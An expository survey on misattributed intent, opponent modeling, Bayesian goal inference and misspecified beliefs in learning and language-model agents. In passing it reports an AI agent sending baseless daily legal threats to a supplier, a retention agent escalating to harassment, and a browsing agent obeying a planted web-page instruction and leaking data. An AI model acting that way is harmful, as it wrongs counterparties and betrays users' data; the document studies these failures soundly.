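# Misattributed intent and flawed opponent models in learning agents

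## What it means to misread another agent's intent

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a language-model agent that ran a simulated vending-machine business. The agent checked its stock for an order once, before the goods had arrived, and accused the supplier of taking its money and shipping nothing. The goods arrived later, but the agent never checked again and sent daily legal threats that called the supplier's response "deliberately evasive".

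Misattributed intent is a false belief about why another agent acted, especially the belief that it meant harm when it did not. The belief matters because it can lead an agent to retaliate for harm it thinks was deliberate, or to preempt an attack it expects by acting first. Political scientists and economists have long studied the problem in the origins of wars, and psychologists have studied it in everyday quarrels. Computer scientists encountered it when they began to build programs that must deal with other programs.

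### Agents and their models of each other

An agent is a program or person that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. *SOM* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, gives the usual formal definition, in which a policy takes the agent's history (what it has observed, done and received as reward) and returns a probability for each available action. The rule can be as simple as "repeat the other player's last move" or as complex as a language model. Other agents usually see only the actions it produces.

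An agent that interacts with others needs some account of how they choose. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, or a class of behavior like "aggressive". Such a model is usually called an opponent model. The term dates from early work on chess and similar games, and researchers use it even when the other agent is a partner. An agent that classifies another as "aggressive" may then switch to a strategy prepared for aggressive players, so one wrong label can affect many later choices.

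Building such a model is hard even with plenty of data. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that learning agents keep changing their policies, so earlier observations may describe a policy the other agent no longer follows. The other agent is also building a model, so each must guess what the other guesses about it, and this regress has no natural end.

Some older programs, called belief-desire-intention agents, derive their decisions from explicitly stored intentions, which an observer can look up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it straightforward to determine whether such an agent acted with a given intention. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) plan implicitly and keep no such record, so the paper uses their behavior instead. It takes the highest and lowest probability with which an agent could have brought an outcome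 about, and places the agent's actual policy between them. An agent near the top of the range did almost everything it could to make the outcome happen. But this calculation requires the policy itself, and an agent that meets a stranger in a market sees only a handful of the stranger's actions. It must infer the causes or intentions behind that behavior, which social psychologists call attribution. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) treats this as a task for language models too, since they interact with one another almost entirely through text.

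*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, uses "want" in a purely behaviorist sense, to mean that an agent behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, whether or not it feels anything. That sense is enough here for describing what a program "wants" or "intends", because intent matters to an observer mainly as a guide to the agent's future behavior. An agent with a hostile goal will probably do harm again, while a slip is little help in predicting what an agent will do next.

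### Harmful acts with harmless causes

Sometimes an agent does not choose the action it takes. Execution noise is chance error that turns an intended action into a different one. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) models it as a fixed probability that each player's intended move flips into its opposite. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem in human organizations, in which a low-level Athenian commander acts more aggressively than Athens's leaders wanted while Sparta looks on.

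Exploration, unlike a slip, is deliberate, but the agent's aim is to gain information. A learner has to try actions to find out what they lead to. Mahadew and Shock's simulated agents, for instance, score an action partly by how much they would learn from it about the other player's policy. If a learner defects once to see what happens, its partner sees the same move that an exploiter would make.

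An agent can also cause harm through poor planning, when it pursues a legitimate end and fails to foresee the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API, the interface through which programs request data. The provider could easily mistake the flood of requests for an attack. In a less clear-cut example from the paper, an operator tells a customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The operator meant no harm, but the agent did intend, in the behaviorist sense, to pressure the customer, so the verdict depends on whose intent one is asking about. The same is true when a browsing agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and starts leaking data, because the malice belongs to whoever planted the text.

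The remaining source is a conflicting goal held without malice. The agent may foresee the harm and accept it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened every state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis comments that the problem lay in the consequences of British policy and had little to do with British desires. Calling this case "harmless" is generous, because the danger to the other side is real and some precaution may be sensible. The mistake would be to conclude that Britain sought Japan's insecurity for its own sake and that bargaining was therefore pointless.

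An observer who can tell these causes apart will respond to each differently. Punishing a slip teaches nothing, but a learner that is exploring will learn from the punishment and may take it as evidence that its partner is hostile. The appropriate response to a badly configured program is to contact its operator, if the operator can be identified.

### Three ways to go wrong

An agent can be wrong about what caused a harm, blaming another agent's decision for something that came from a slip, a delay or a third party. It can also be right that the other agent chose the act but wrong about the motive, as when it mistakes exploration for betrayal or a defensive fleet for an invasion force. Finally, it can get the facts and the motive right and still respond far too harshly, for instance by destroying a profitable partnership over one small, deliberate cheat.

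Mistakes about cause, mistakes about intent, and disproportionate responses all look like retaliation from outside, so an experiment that records only whether an agent retaliated cannot distinguish them. They need different remedies. Better monitoring helps an agent identify causes, but it doesn't help one that sees every act correctly and assumes the worst about the reason. More accurate beliefs won't fix disproportion, because that fault lies in how the agent turns beliefs into actions.

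Acemoglu and Wolitzky classify these errors differently. They define mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misperception as imperfect observation of its actions. These are close to the errors about motive and cause. They have no category for disproportion because their players always choose the best response to what they believe. They add misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how much it currently trusts. Suppose A cooperates, but B sees a defection and retaliates. A does not know what B saw, so the retaliation looks unprovoked and seems to give A a good reason to hit back. In their model of repeated encounters, two peaceable players eventually settle into peace if both can see when a misperception occurs, but conflict can become permanent if each player's perceptions are private.

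### Two games

Theorists study these situations with games, small tables that list what each player gets for each combination of choices. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to an experiment in early 1950, in which two colleagues of the investigators played it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. A player cooperates by taking the action that helps both players and defects by gaining at the other's expense. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

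| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so two players who each follow this reasoning get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Jervis notes that defection is the only rational response if they play only once. Repetition changes this, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. But that prospect deters defection only if the players can recognize it, and because defecting against a cooperator earns 5, greed is always a believable explanation for a move that hurts the other player.

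A different game captures the fear of attack. Each side can strike or wait.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | −5, 1 |
| A strikes | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

Nobody gains by striking a player who waits, since a lone striker gets 1 and could have had 3. The one reason to strike is the expectation that the other side will, because −2 is better than −5. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, distinguish greed from fear as motives for conflict, and with these payoffs only fear is left. The structure is that of the stag hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if they cooperate, but who may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call their version the security dilemma. (Adding 2 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns the table into theirs, with 1 for peace, 0 for mutual conflict, 0.6 for the lone striker and −0.6 for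 the victim.)

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up in a war that neither wants because each fears what the other fears. In his example, quoted in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on. A false belief about intent is especially hard to correct here because acting on it can make it true. An agent that prepares to strike gives the other side a reason to strike, and then sees its suspicion confirmed.

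### What one defection proves

Return to the prisoner's dilemma and add 10% execution noise, so that one intended move in ten comes out as its opposite. A sees B defect. How likely is it that B meant to cooperate? That depends on A's prior, the probability A gave to cooperative intent before seeing the move. The probability afterwards is the posterior, and Mahadew and Shock write Bayes' rule for this case as

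P(B meant to cooperate | B defected) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

where ε is the noise rate and p the prior. Counting makes it easier to follow. Take 1,000 rounds and a prior of 95%. B means to cooperate in 950 rounds and slips in 95 of them. B means to defect in the other 50 and succeeds in 45. A therefore sees 140 defections, and 95 of them, or 68%, are accidents. With a prior of 80% the count is 80 accidents against 180 deliberate defections, and the chance of cooperative intent falls to 31%.

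So two observers can watch the same move, use the same correct rule, and reach opposite conclusions. Mahadew and Shock show that hostility is the likelier explanation when the prior probability of good intent is below 1 − ε, here 90%. After a second defection, even the trusting observer would think hostility likelier. Each defection divides the odds of good intent by nine, so if B's intention stays the same throughout, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 9 after the first and 19 to 81 after the second, a probability of about 19%.

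The exact form of the noise matters less than the prior. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the error comes from the observer instead of the actor, and the observer can mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one but never the reverse. At the same 10% rate, their formula gives 66% and 29%. The damage does change, since an actor's slip harms the observer and a misperceived act doesn't.

Even a perfect reasoner will make mistakes here. An observer with the 80% prior who treats every defection as hostile raises a false alarm, judging a harmless agent hostile, in 80 of 260 cases. An observer with the 95% prior who forgives every defection commits a miss, judging a hostile agent harmless, in 45 of 140. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes, so an observer needs more than a posterior to decide whether to act. Since these mistakes can occur without bias, one wrong accusation is poor evidence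 of bias unless one knows the noise rate and what the accuser had reason to believe beforehand.

All this assumes that the observer's hypothesis set, the explanations it can consider, includes accidents. Mahadew and Shock point out that standard learning programs often treat the executed move as the whole state of the game. Such a program has no variable for what the other player intended, so it cannot represent a slip, and it retaliates too often. Its hypothesis set is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true explanation.

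### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish what follows from given assumptions for every agent that satisfies them, as with the 90% line, but not whether a real agent satisfies them. Simulated learners come closer to behavior, and the experimenter knows every intention exactly because the experimenter programmed the noise. However, the simulations are simple. Mahadew and Shock's agents play two-player games with two actions per player, and the version that reasons about intent receives the true noise rate in advance, which few agents outside a simulation could expect.

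Experiments on people can reveal hostile attribution bias, a person's tendency to read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, and can test what makes it stronger or weaker, but they give no direct evidence about programs. Written tests of language models cost little to run, and they let researchers change one detail of a story and see whether the model's judgment changes. These tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, but they have a serious limitation because the relevant facts are already given in the text. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests separately whether a model can predict an opponent's action, respond well to it, and earn a good payoff. It finds it easier to show that models can use information about an opponent than that they can infer it from play.

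In games between language models, misreading an opponent's intent affects what happens next, and the organizers still know which acts were accidents. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), accidental escalations occurred in 18 of 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the models were prompted to consider doing so, and opponents attributed the accidents to character. The paper calls this a textbook attribution error. That judgment may be too quick, because one of the suspicious models was facing an opponent that had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. This is some evidence about character, and nobody had offered the model another explanation.

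Language-model agents working in sandboxes or in the world provide the most realistic cases but the weakest controls. A transcript can show what an agent wrote about another's motives before it acted, but not whether the written reason caused the action. A sandbox's designers at least know what really happened to the goods. Outside a sandbox, a victim such as the overwhelmed API provider in *Who Owns This Agent?* may have only the traffic, with no link to the account behind it and nobody to ask.

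## Inferring goals from a few actions

The calculation for a single defection was easy because each intention had one matching move, but most actions fit many goals. A stranger walking north may be heading for the depot, for the town behind it, or nowhere in particular, so an observer needs a way to judge how well walking north fits each possibility.

The standard method is to work out what an agent with each candidate goal would probably do, then favor the goals under which the observed actions were likely. This reverses planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it. Computer scientists call the method plan recognition or goal recognition, and psychologists call it inverse planning. It assumes that the other agent acts reasonably well for whatever goal it has. Without some such assumption, any action would be compatible with any goal, and the observer could learn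 nothing about the goal from watching.

### How much skill to assume

Most of this work uses one formula for "reasonably well":

P(a | g) = exp(β·Q(a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(b, g))

Q(a, g) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g, and the sum runs over every action b open to the agent. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for the goal, and the rationality parameter β sets how steeply. The agent picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed actions given that goal.

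Suppose a guard program watches a traveler who can step toward a depot or away from it. Stepping toward it is one unit better than stepping away for a raider and one unit worse for a courier, whose road leads elsewhere. A raider steps toward the depot with probability e^β/(e^β + 1) and a courier with probability 1/(e^β + 1), so seeing one such step multiplies the odds of "raider" by e^β. If 1% of travelers are raiders, the probability that this traveler is one rises to e^β/(e^β + 99) after that step, so the guard's conclusion depends on β.

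| Assumed β | Chance that a courier takes the step | Odds of "raider" multiply by | Probability of "raider" after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 148 | 60% |

The middle row matches the 10% execution noise of the earlier example. The traveler takes the same step in every row. In the last row, the guard assumes that couriers almost never make a mistake, so it treats the step as strong evidence of a raid. If β is really 1, about 266 couriers and 7 raiders among 1,000 travelers will take the step, and this guard will rate all 273 of them as probable raiders.

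The value of β also depends on the units of Q, since doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β. A guard that overestimates how bad a detour is for a courier therefore makes the same error as one that overestimates the courier's skill.

Earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a heuristic value, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their simulations, a program had to infer from a person's choices which colored squares of a grid the person valued. Overestimating β hurt the program's inferences much more than underestimating it. They also give a proof that explains why. When a person chooses perfectly, the true preferences remain a best-fitting explanation whatever β the observer assumes, but when the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true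 preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They advise erring on the low side. That seems right for a robot learning to serve someone, but it only partly applies to hostile strangers. At β = 1, the guard needs to see five steps toward the depot before it considers a raid more likely than not, and a real raider could use that time.

It is better to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues do this by asking people to pursue goals that the program already knows, collecting five responses for each of four goals. A stranger in a market won't agree to such a test. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the expected reliability of each judgment when training language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. A guard could likewise give less weight to a step taken in fog.

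Some errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because the large one is farther away than that. An observer who expects random errors concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. In the paper's simulations, the accuracy lost by using the wrong model of error was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. However, the noise model used a fixed β of 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to data improves inference even for people with systematic biases, so some of the loss may have come from a β that assumed too much skill.

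### How people do it

People's own judgments fit this kind of calculation closely, at least in simple settings. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot crossing a small maze toward one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall instead of through its gap, viewers rated the goal just beyond the gap as less likely. The same path around a solid wall gave them much less information. How much an action reveals about a goal depends on the alternatives the agent passed up, so an agent that wants to be understood can choose its path with an observer in mind.

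In a second experiment, another 16 people judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point on its path. In a third, 23 people saw up to four paths and predicted a new one. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

| Model of the dot | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Predicted new path |
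|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does nearly as well as the best model in the first column because they agree on most paths. Its failures occur on paths where the latest move is ambiguous but the earlier moves are not.

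In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model has to treat every detour as a mistake, while the changing-goal model can explain some detours as changes of goal and so attribute more skill to the dot. An estimate of β therefore depends partly on which explanations the observer has available, and is not a pure measure of the other agent's competence.

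These correlations measure how well the models agree with the viewers, not how often either would be right about a real agent. Baker and colleagues also told viewers that each dot was an intelligent alien moving toward a goal, so viewers did not have to judge whether the movement was deliberate. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) brought the approach closer to the question of hostility by modeling how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box.

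### Plans with missing pieces

The viewers saw every move, but an observer in the world usually sees some actions and misses others. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, deal with this by asking an ordinary planning program two questions about each candidate goal G. How much does the cheapest plan cost if it includes the observed actions O in order, and how much does the cheapest plan cost if it does not? The difference Δ between the first cost and the second gives

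P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

A goal scores well if reaching it without the observed actions would have required a much worse plan. An earlier version of the method assumed that agents act optimally, so it discarded any goal for which the observed actions were not part of an optimal plan. In one example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid toward one of six goals by a route that is optimal for none of them. The earlier version would have rejected all six goals, while the new one ranks them.

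Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including word puzzles with lettered blocks, parcel delivery and attacks on computer servers, with 15 problems at each level of observation. When the program was given only 10% of the actions, the true goal was among its top-ranked goals in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain. When it was given 50% or more, the true goal was always among them, provided that the planner found optimal plans. In the block puzzles, the score was 100% even with 10% of the actions, but an average of six of the 20 possible words tied for first place.

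Language models can attempt the same task without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving them the rules of a domain, a list of candidate goals and part of an action sequence, then asking for the probability of each goal. The study compared the models with a conventional program that counts landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must contain. An answer again counted as correct if the true goal was among those ranked highest.

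| Recognizer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen | Goals tied for first at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing usable. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, and the paper concludes that it relied on general knowledge of the domain and failed to integrate new evidence. Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. Part of the reason may be how much each one wrote. GPT-OSS-20B produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The prompt required scores before any explanation, so a model that did little thinking before it answered had little chance to work through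 the actions one by one. The paper leaves open whether asking for reasoning first would help.

### Agents that plan badly

The formula with β treats each action as a separate draw, so it assumes that errors occur independently, but real mistakes tend to persist. Suppose the courier has misread the map and takes five steps toward the depot. At β = 1, each step multiplies the odds of "raider" by 2.7. Because the guard counts a single mistake five times, it ends up 60% sure that the courier is a raider, the same probability the overconfident guard reached after one step.

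*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models an agent's errors as errors in planning rather than in acting. The agent searches for a plan until it exhausts a limited, random budget, follows the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. A program that uses this model can infer a goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In one test, an agent wants a blue gem but uses its only key on the first door in the way and gets stuck. The program still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because a planner with a short horizon would make that mistake.

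The planning model was compared with a version of the β formula that had been given every path in advance, because without that help the formula did little better than chance in most domains. In a maze with three gems, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the path, against 44% for the formula. After three quarters of the path, the formula was ahead, 80% to 74%. In a domain with 20 possible attacks on servers, the formula led throughout and reached 100%, against 87% for the planning model. The planning model's advantages are that it needs no preview of the paths and is more accurate early in the gem maze.

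The planning model also resembles human judgment more closely than the formula does. Eight people rated ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and their ratings correlated at 0.89 with the planning model and 0.51 with the formula. When the agent turned back, the formula still rated the old goal more likely, because an agent subject to random noise may well undo its own moves.

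The planning model also requires an assumption about how the other agent plans. In a block puzzle, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents planned with a much cruder rule of thumb than the one assumed. On paths produced by five people, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in the block puzzle.

### Committing too early

Considering every goal and every plan takes too much computation, so programs like this one keep a limited set of guesses. Each guess pairs a goal with a partial plan and carries a weight. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set from the old one, picking guesses in proportion to their weights, so the weak ones tend to disappear. Ordinary updating cannot bring them back, because it multiplies each guess's probability by how well that guess predicts the next action, and a dropped guess has a probability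 of zero.

The guard with β = 5 has just put the probability of a raid at 60%. If it can store only one hypothesis, it keeps "raider" and drops "courier". The traveler then notices the mistake and takes two steps away from the depot. A guard that kept both hypotheses lowers the probability of a raid back to 1% after the first step and to below 0.01% after the second. The guard with one hypothesis remains certain that it faces a raider and can only interpret the retreat as a raider's error.

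Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a step that proposes goals close to the agent's latest position, including goals the program dropped earlier. It accepts or rejects each one by how well it explains the whole path. The accuracy figures above come from runs without this step, so they don't show how much it helps. Waiting for more actions would help in some cases. In Ramírez and Geffner's grid example, two other goals ranked above the true goal after the seventh step, and the true goal did not rank first until the eleventh.

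Language models can also commit to a guess too early. When GPT-5.4 was given 30% of the actions instead of 10%, its average list of top-ranked goals shrank from 4.6 to 2.0, and the share of lists containing the true goal fell from 47% to 37%. In one problem, it correctly narrowed the possible goals to four and then chose a wrong one.

An agent can recover from a wrong inference if it has a record of the raw evidence. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's estimate of its opponent, sentence by sentence, in the fourteenth round of a game against a player that always cooperates. The model first concluded that the opponent cooperated in most rounds but not all, then reread the history several times and corrected itself. Once it understood that the opponent would never retaliate, it decided to defect. This is one episode, but it contrasts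 with that of the vending-machine agent, which never looked at its stock again.

### What to infer

So far "intent" has meant a goal from a list. Learning agents often use a less explicit string of numbers, which a neural network computes from the interaction up to that point and feeds into the agent's own policy. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) stays close to inverse planning. Its agent runs its own policy from the other agent's position and looks for the goal that would have made it act the same way. In a game where two players collect coins and each has a secret color, this agent scored higher than the alternatives that did not infer a goal. The method assumes that the other agent would act as the observer would, so a skilled observer would probably misread a beginner.

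Most later systems train the network to predict one target, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single target works everywhere, using simplified poker, a predator-and-prey chase, a foraging game and a football scenario. A method based on the opponent's actions and observations did well in poker, where a hand lasts two or three moves, but struggled in the chase and in foraging. A method based on future states was among the best in foraging but did worse than an agent with no opponent model in one version of the chase.

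Their system trains four networks to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. It learns how to weight the four in each game. The system matched or beat the existing methods in nearly every setting, while each network used alone did poorly in at least one game. The opponents' policies were fixed, so the result provides little evidence about how the system would perform with partners that are learning.

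This is good evidence that the useful representation depends on the task, but a representation can help an agent earn reward without being correct about motives. The network that predicts the agent's own rewards was the most important of the four in two of the games. That network might not distinguish a clumsy partner from a malicious one if both reduced the agent's reward by the same amount. *Beyond Successful Play* guards against a similar confusion by scoring prediction and payoff separately.

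### The limits of tests with a short list of goals

Apart from the work on learned representations, nearly every accuracy figure in this section comes from a test that gave the observer a list of two to about 20 goals that included the right one. Such a test measures how well a program chooses among the listed goals, not whether it would have thought of the right one itself or noticed if it were missing. In both server-attack domains, every listed goal is an attack, so even a program that scores 100% has no way to conclude that it is watching an administrator run a backup.

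Accidents are rare in these tests as well. Gusmão and colleagues exclude observations in which some actions are wrong. Ramírez and Geffner took the actions from optimal plans in four of their six domains, including the server attacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to the real problem because their agents make mistakes, but always while pursuing one of the listed goals.

The tests also treat all goals as equally likely beforehand. This makes methods easier to compare, but the results are misleading about hostility because attackers are usually rare. If a recognizer is right about 90% of raiders and 90% of couriers, then among ten raiders and 990 couriers it catches nine raiders and wrongly flags 99 couriers, so only about one in twelve flagged travelers is a raider.

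## When the true explanation is not among the hypotheses

A test of goal recognition includes the true goal among the candidates, but outside a test it may be missing. A designer can exclude the true explanation by accident. Albrecht and Stone note that assuming another agent's choices are deterministic makes it much easier to model, but rules out the possibility that the agent makes mistakes. Even a long record of behavior usually does not correct the observer, because an observer that updates by Bayes' rule becomes certain of whichever available explanation fits best, even if all of them are false.

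### The least wrong hypothesis wins

Suppose an observer knows of only two kinds of agent, "friendly" ones that defect in 5% of rounds and "hostile" ones that defect in 60%. It meets a clumsy agent that always means to cooperate but defects by mistake in 30% of rounds. A defection is 12 times as likely from a hostile agent as from a friendly one, so each defection multiplies the odds of "hostile" by 12. Each cooperative move multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Ten typical rounds contain three defections and seven cooperative moves, which raise the odds about fourfold. After 50 such rounds the odds have grown about 1,100-fold, and an observer that began with a 5% suspicion is 98% sure that the agent is hostile.

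Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If outcome x really has probability p(x), and the hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

This is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. For the clumsy agent, the two hypotheses compare as follows.

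| Hypothesis | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) | 0.32 |
| Hostile | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.60) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.40) | 0.18 |

Neither hypothesis fits well, but "hostile" is closer by 0.14 nats a round. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show why the difference matters. By the law of large numbers, the odds of one hypothesis against another after n rounds are roughly the prior odds times exp(n × the difference in divergence). After 50 rounds, the odds in favor of "hostile" have grown by a factor of roughly exp(0.14 × 50), or about 1,100.

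The general result comes from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Let Θ be a finite hypothesis set, and let Θ* contain the members of Θ with the smallest divergence from the truth. Under certain conditions, as the number of observations n grows,

P(Θ* | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1

If Θ contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and the observer learns the truth. Otherwise the observer settles on the false hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version of this result for infinite hypothesis sets, where the probability concentrates near the closest hypotheses.

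With these two hypotheses, the observer will eventually call any agent hostile if it defects more than about 26% of the time and friendly if it defects less, whatever the agent intends. At the exact threshold, the hypotheses fit equally well, and the odds fluctuate without ever settling. Berk gives an example of this kind of failure to converge.

An observer's prior strongly affected its verdict after a single defection, but over many rounds the prior only delays the verdict. An observer that starts with a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 still passes 50% after about 66 typical rounds. About 22% of clumsy agents will, by chance, defect 12 times or fewer in 50 rounds, which lowers the observer's suspicion. Over 500 rounds, only about 2% will defect rarely enough to lower it, so a longer record makes the wrong verdict more common.

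Adding the missing hypothesis fixes this example. If the observer gives "clumsy, 30%" a prior of 1%, that hypothesis has a posterior above 99.9% after 50 typical rounds. But the divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts actions. A schemer that deliberately defects in a random 30% of rounds produces the same record as the clumsy agent, and no number of rounds will distinguish them. The observer would need another kind of evidence, such as whether the agent repairs the damage.

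### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

An agent that acts on its belief, rather than only watching, changes what it will see. Suppose A is sure that B always defects, so A defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. But B actually repeats A's last move, so it defects every time, as A expected, and both lose the benefits of cooperation. A could discover its mistake by cooperating once, at a loss of one point, but it sees no reason to do so.

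Fudenberg and Levine described such situations in general terms in 1993 and called them self-confirming equilibria. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. A's hypothesis set may well include B's real rule, so this failure does not require misspecification.

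Watching other players can be a slow substitute for trying something. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) considers strategies that depend only on the previous round. Three of them produce almost constant defection when everyone uses the same one. The first always defects, the second cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and the third cooperates only after the two players have made different moves. An observer can tell them apart only when somebody makes a move by mistake. If one move in 1,000 is a mistake, the observer must watch far more than 1,000 moves.

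But the best replies to these strategies differ. An observer that thinks all three equally likely should try a more cooperative strategy if cooperating lowers its own payoff by less than about half of what the other player gains, whereas an observer certain that the other player always defects should defect. So in this model, a population can move out of mutual defection when its members are uncertain about each other's strategies.

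Esponda and Pouzo combine untested beliefs with misspecified ones. They weight each hypothesis's divergence by how often the player takes each action. In a simplified form,

K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) D(p_a‖q_θ,a)

where σ(a) is the probability that the player takes action a, p_a is the true distribution of what follows, and q_θ,a is the distribution under hypothesis θ. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every player believes only hypotheses that make K as small as possible, and plays a strategy that is best given that belief. An action the player never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about it at no cost.

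One of their examples concerns an instructor who praises or criticizes students. The feedback has no effect, and each performance is independent of the last, so a better performance usually follows an unusually bad one, and a worse performance usually follows an unusually good one. The instructor considers only hypotheses in which the next performance equals the last one plus some effect of the feedback. If the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest, criticism seems to raise the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and praise seems to lower it by as much. The instructor then starts criticizing some good performances too, and the new results still seem to justify the criticism. An agent that retaliates after every unusually bad round could conclude in the same way that its retaliation caused the recovery.

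### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which learners do come to predict each other. Its players repeat a game forever, update their beliefs about the other's strategy by Bayes' rule, and always play a best response to those beliefs. The condition, called a grain of truth, is that each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Both players then learn to predict future play accurately and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

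Accurate prediction does not guarantee good relations. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect and expect each other to do so are in a Nash equilibrium.

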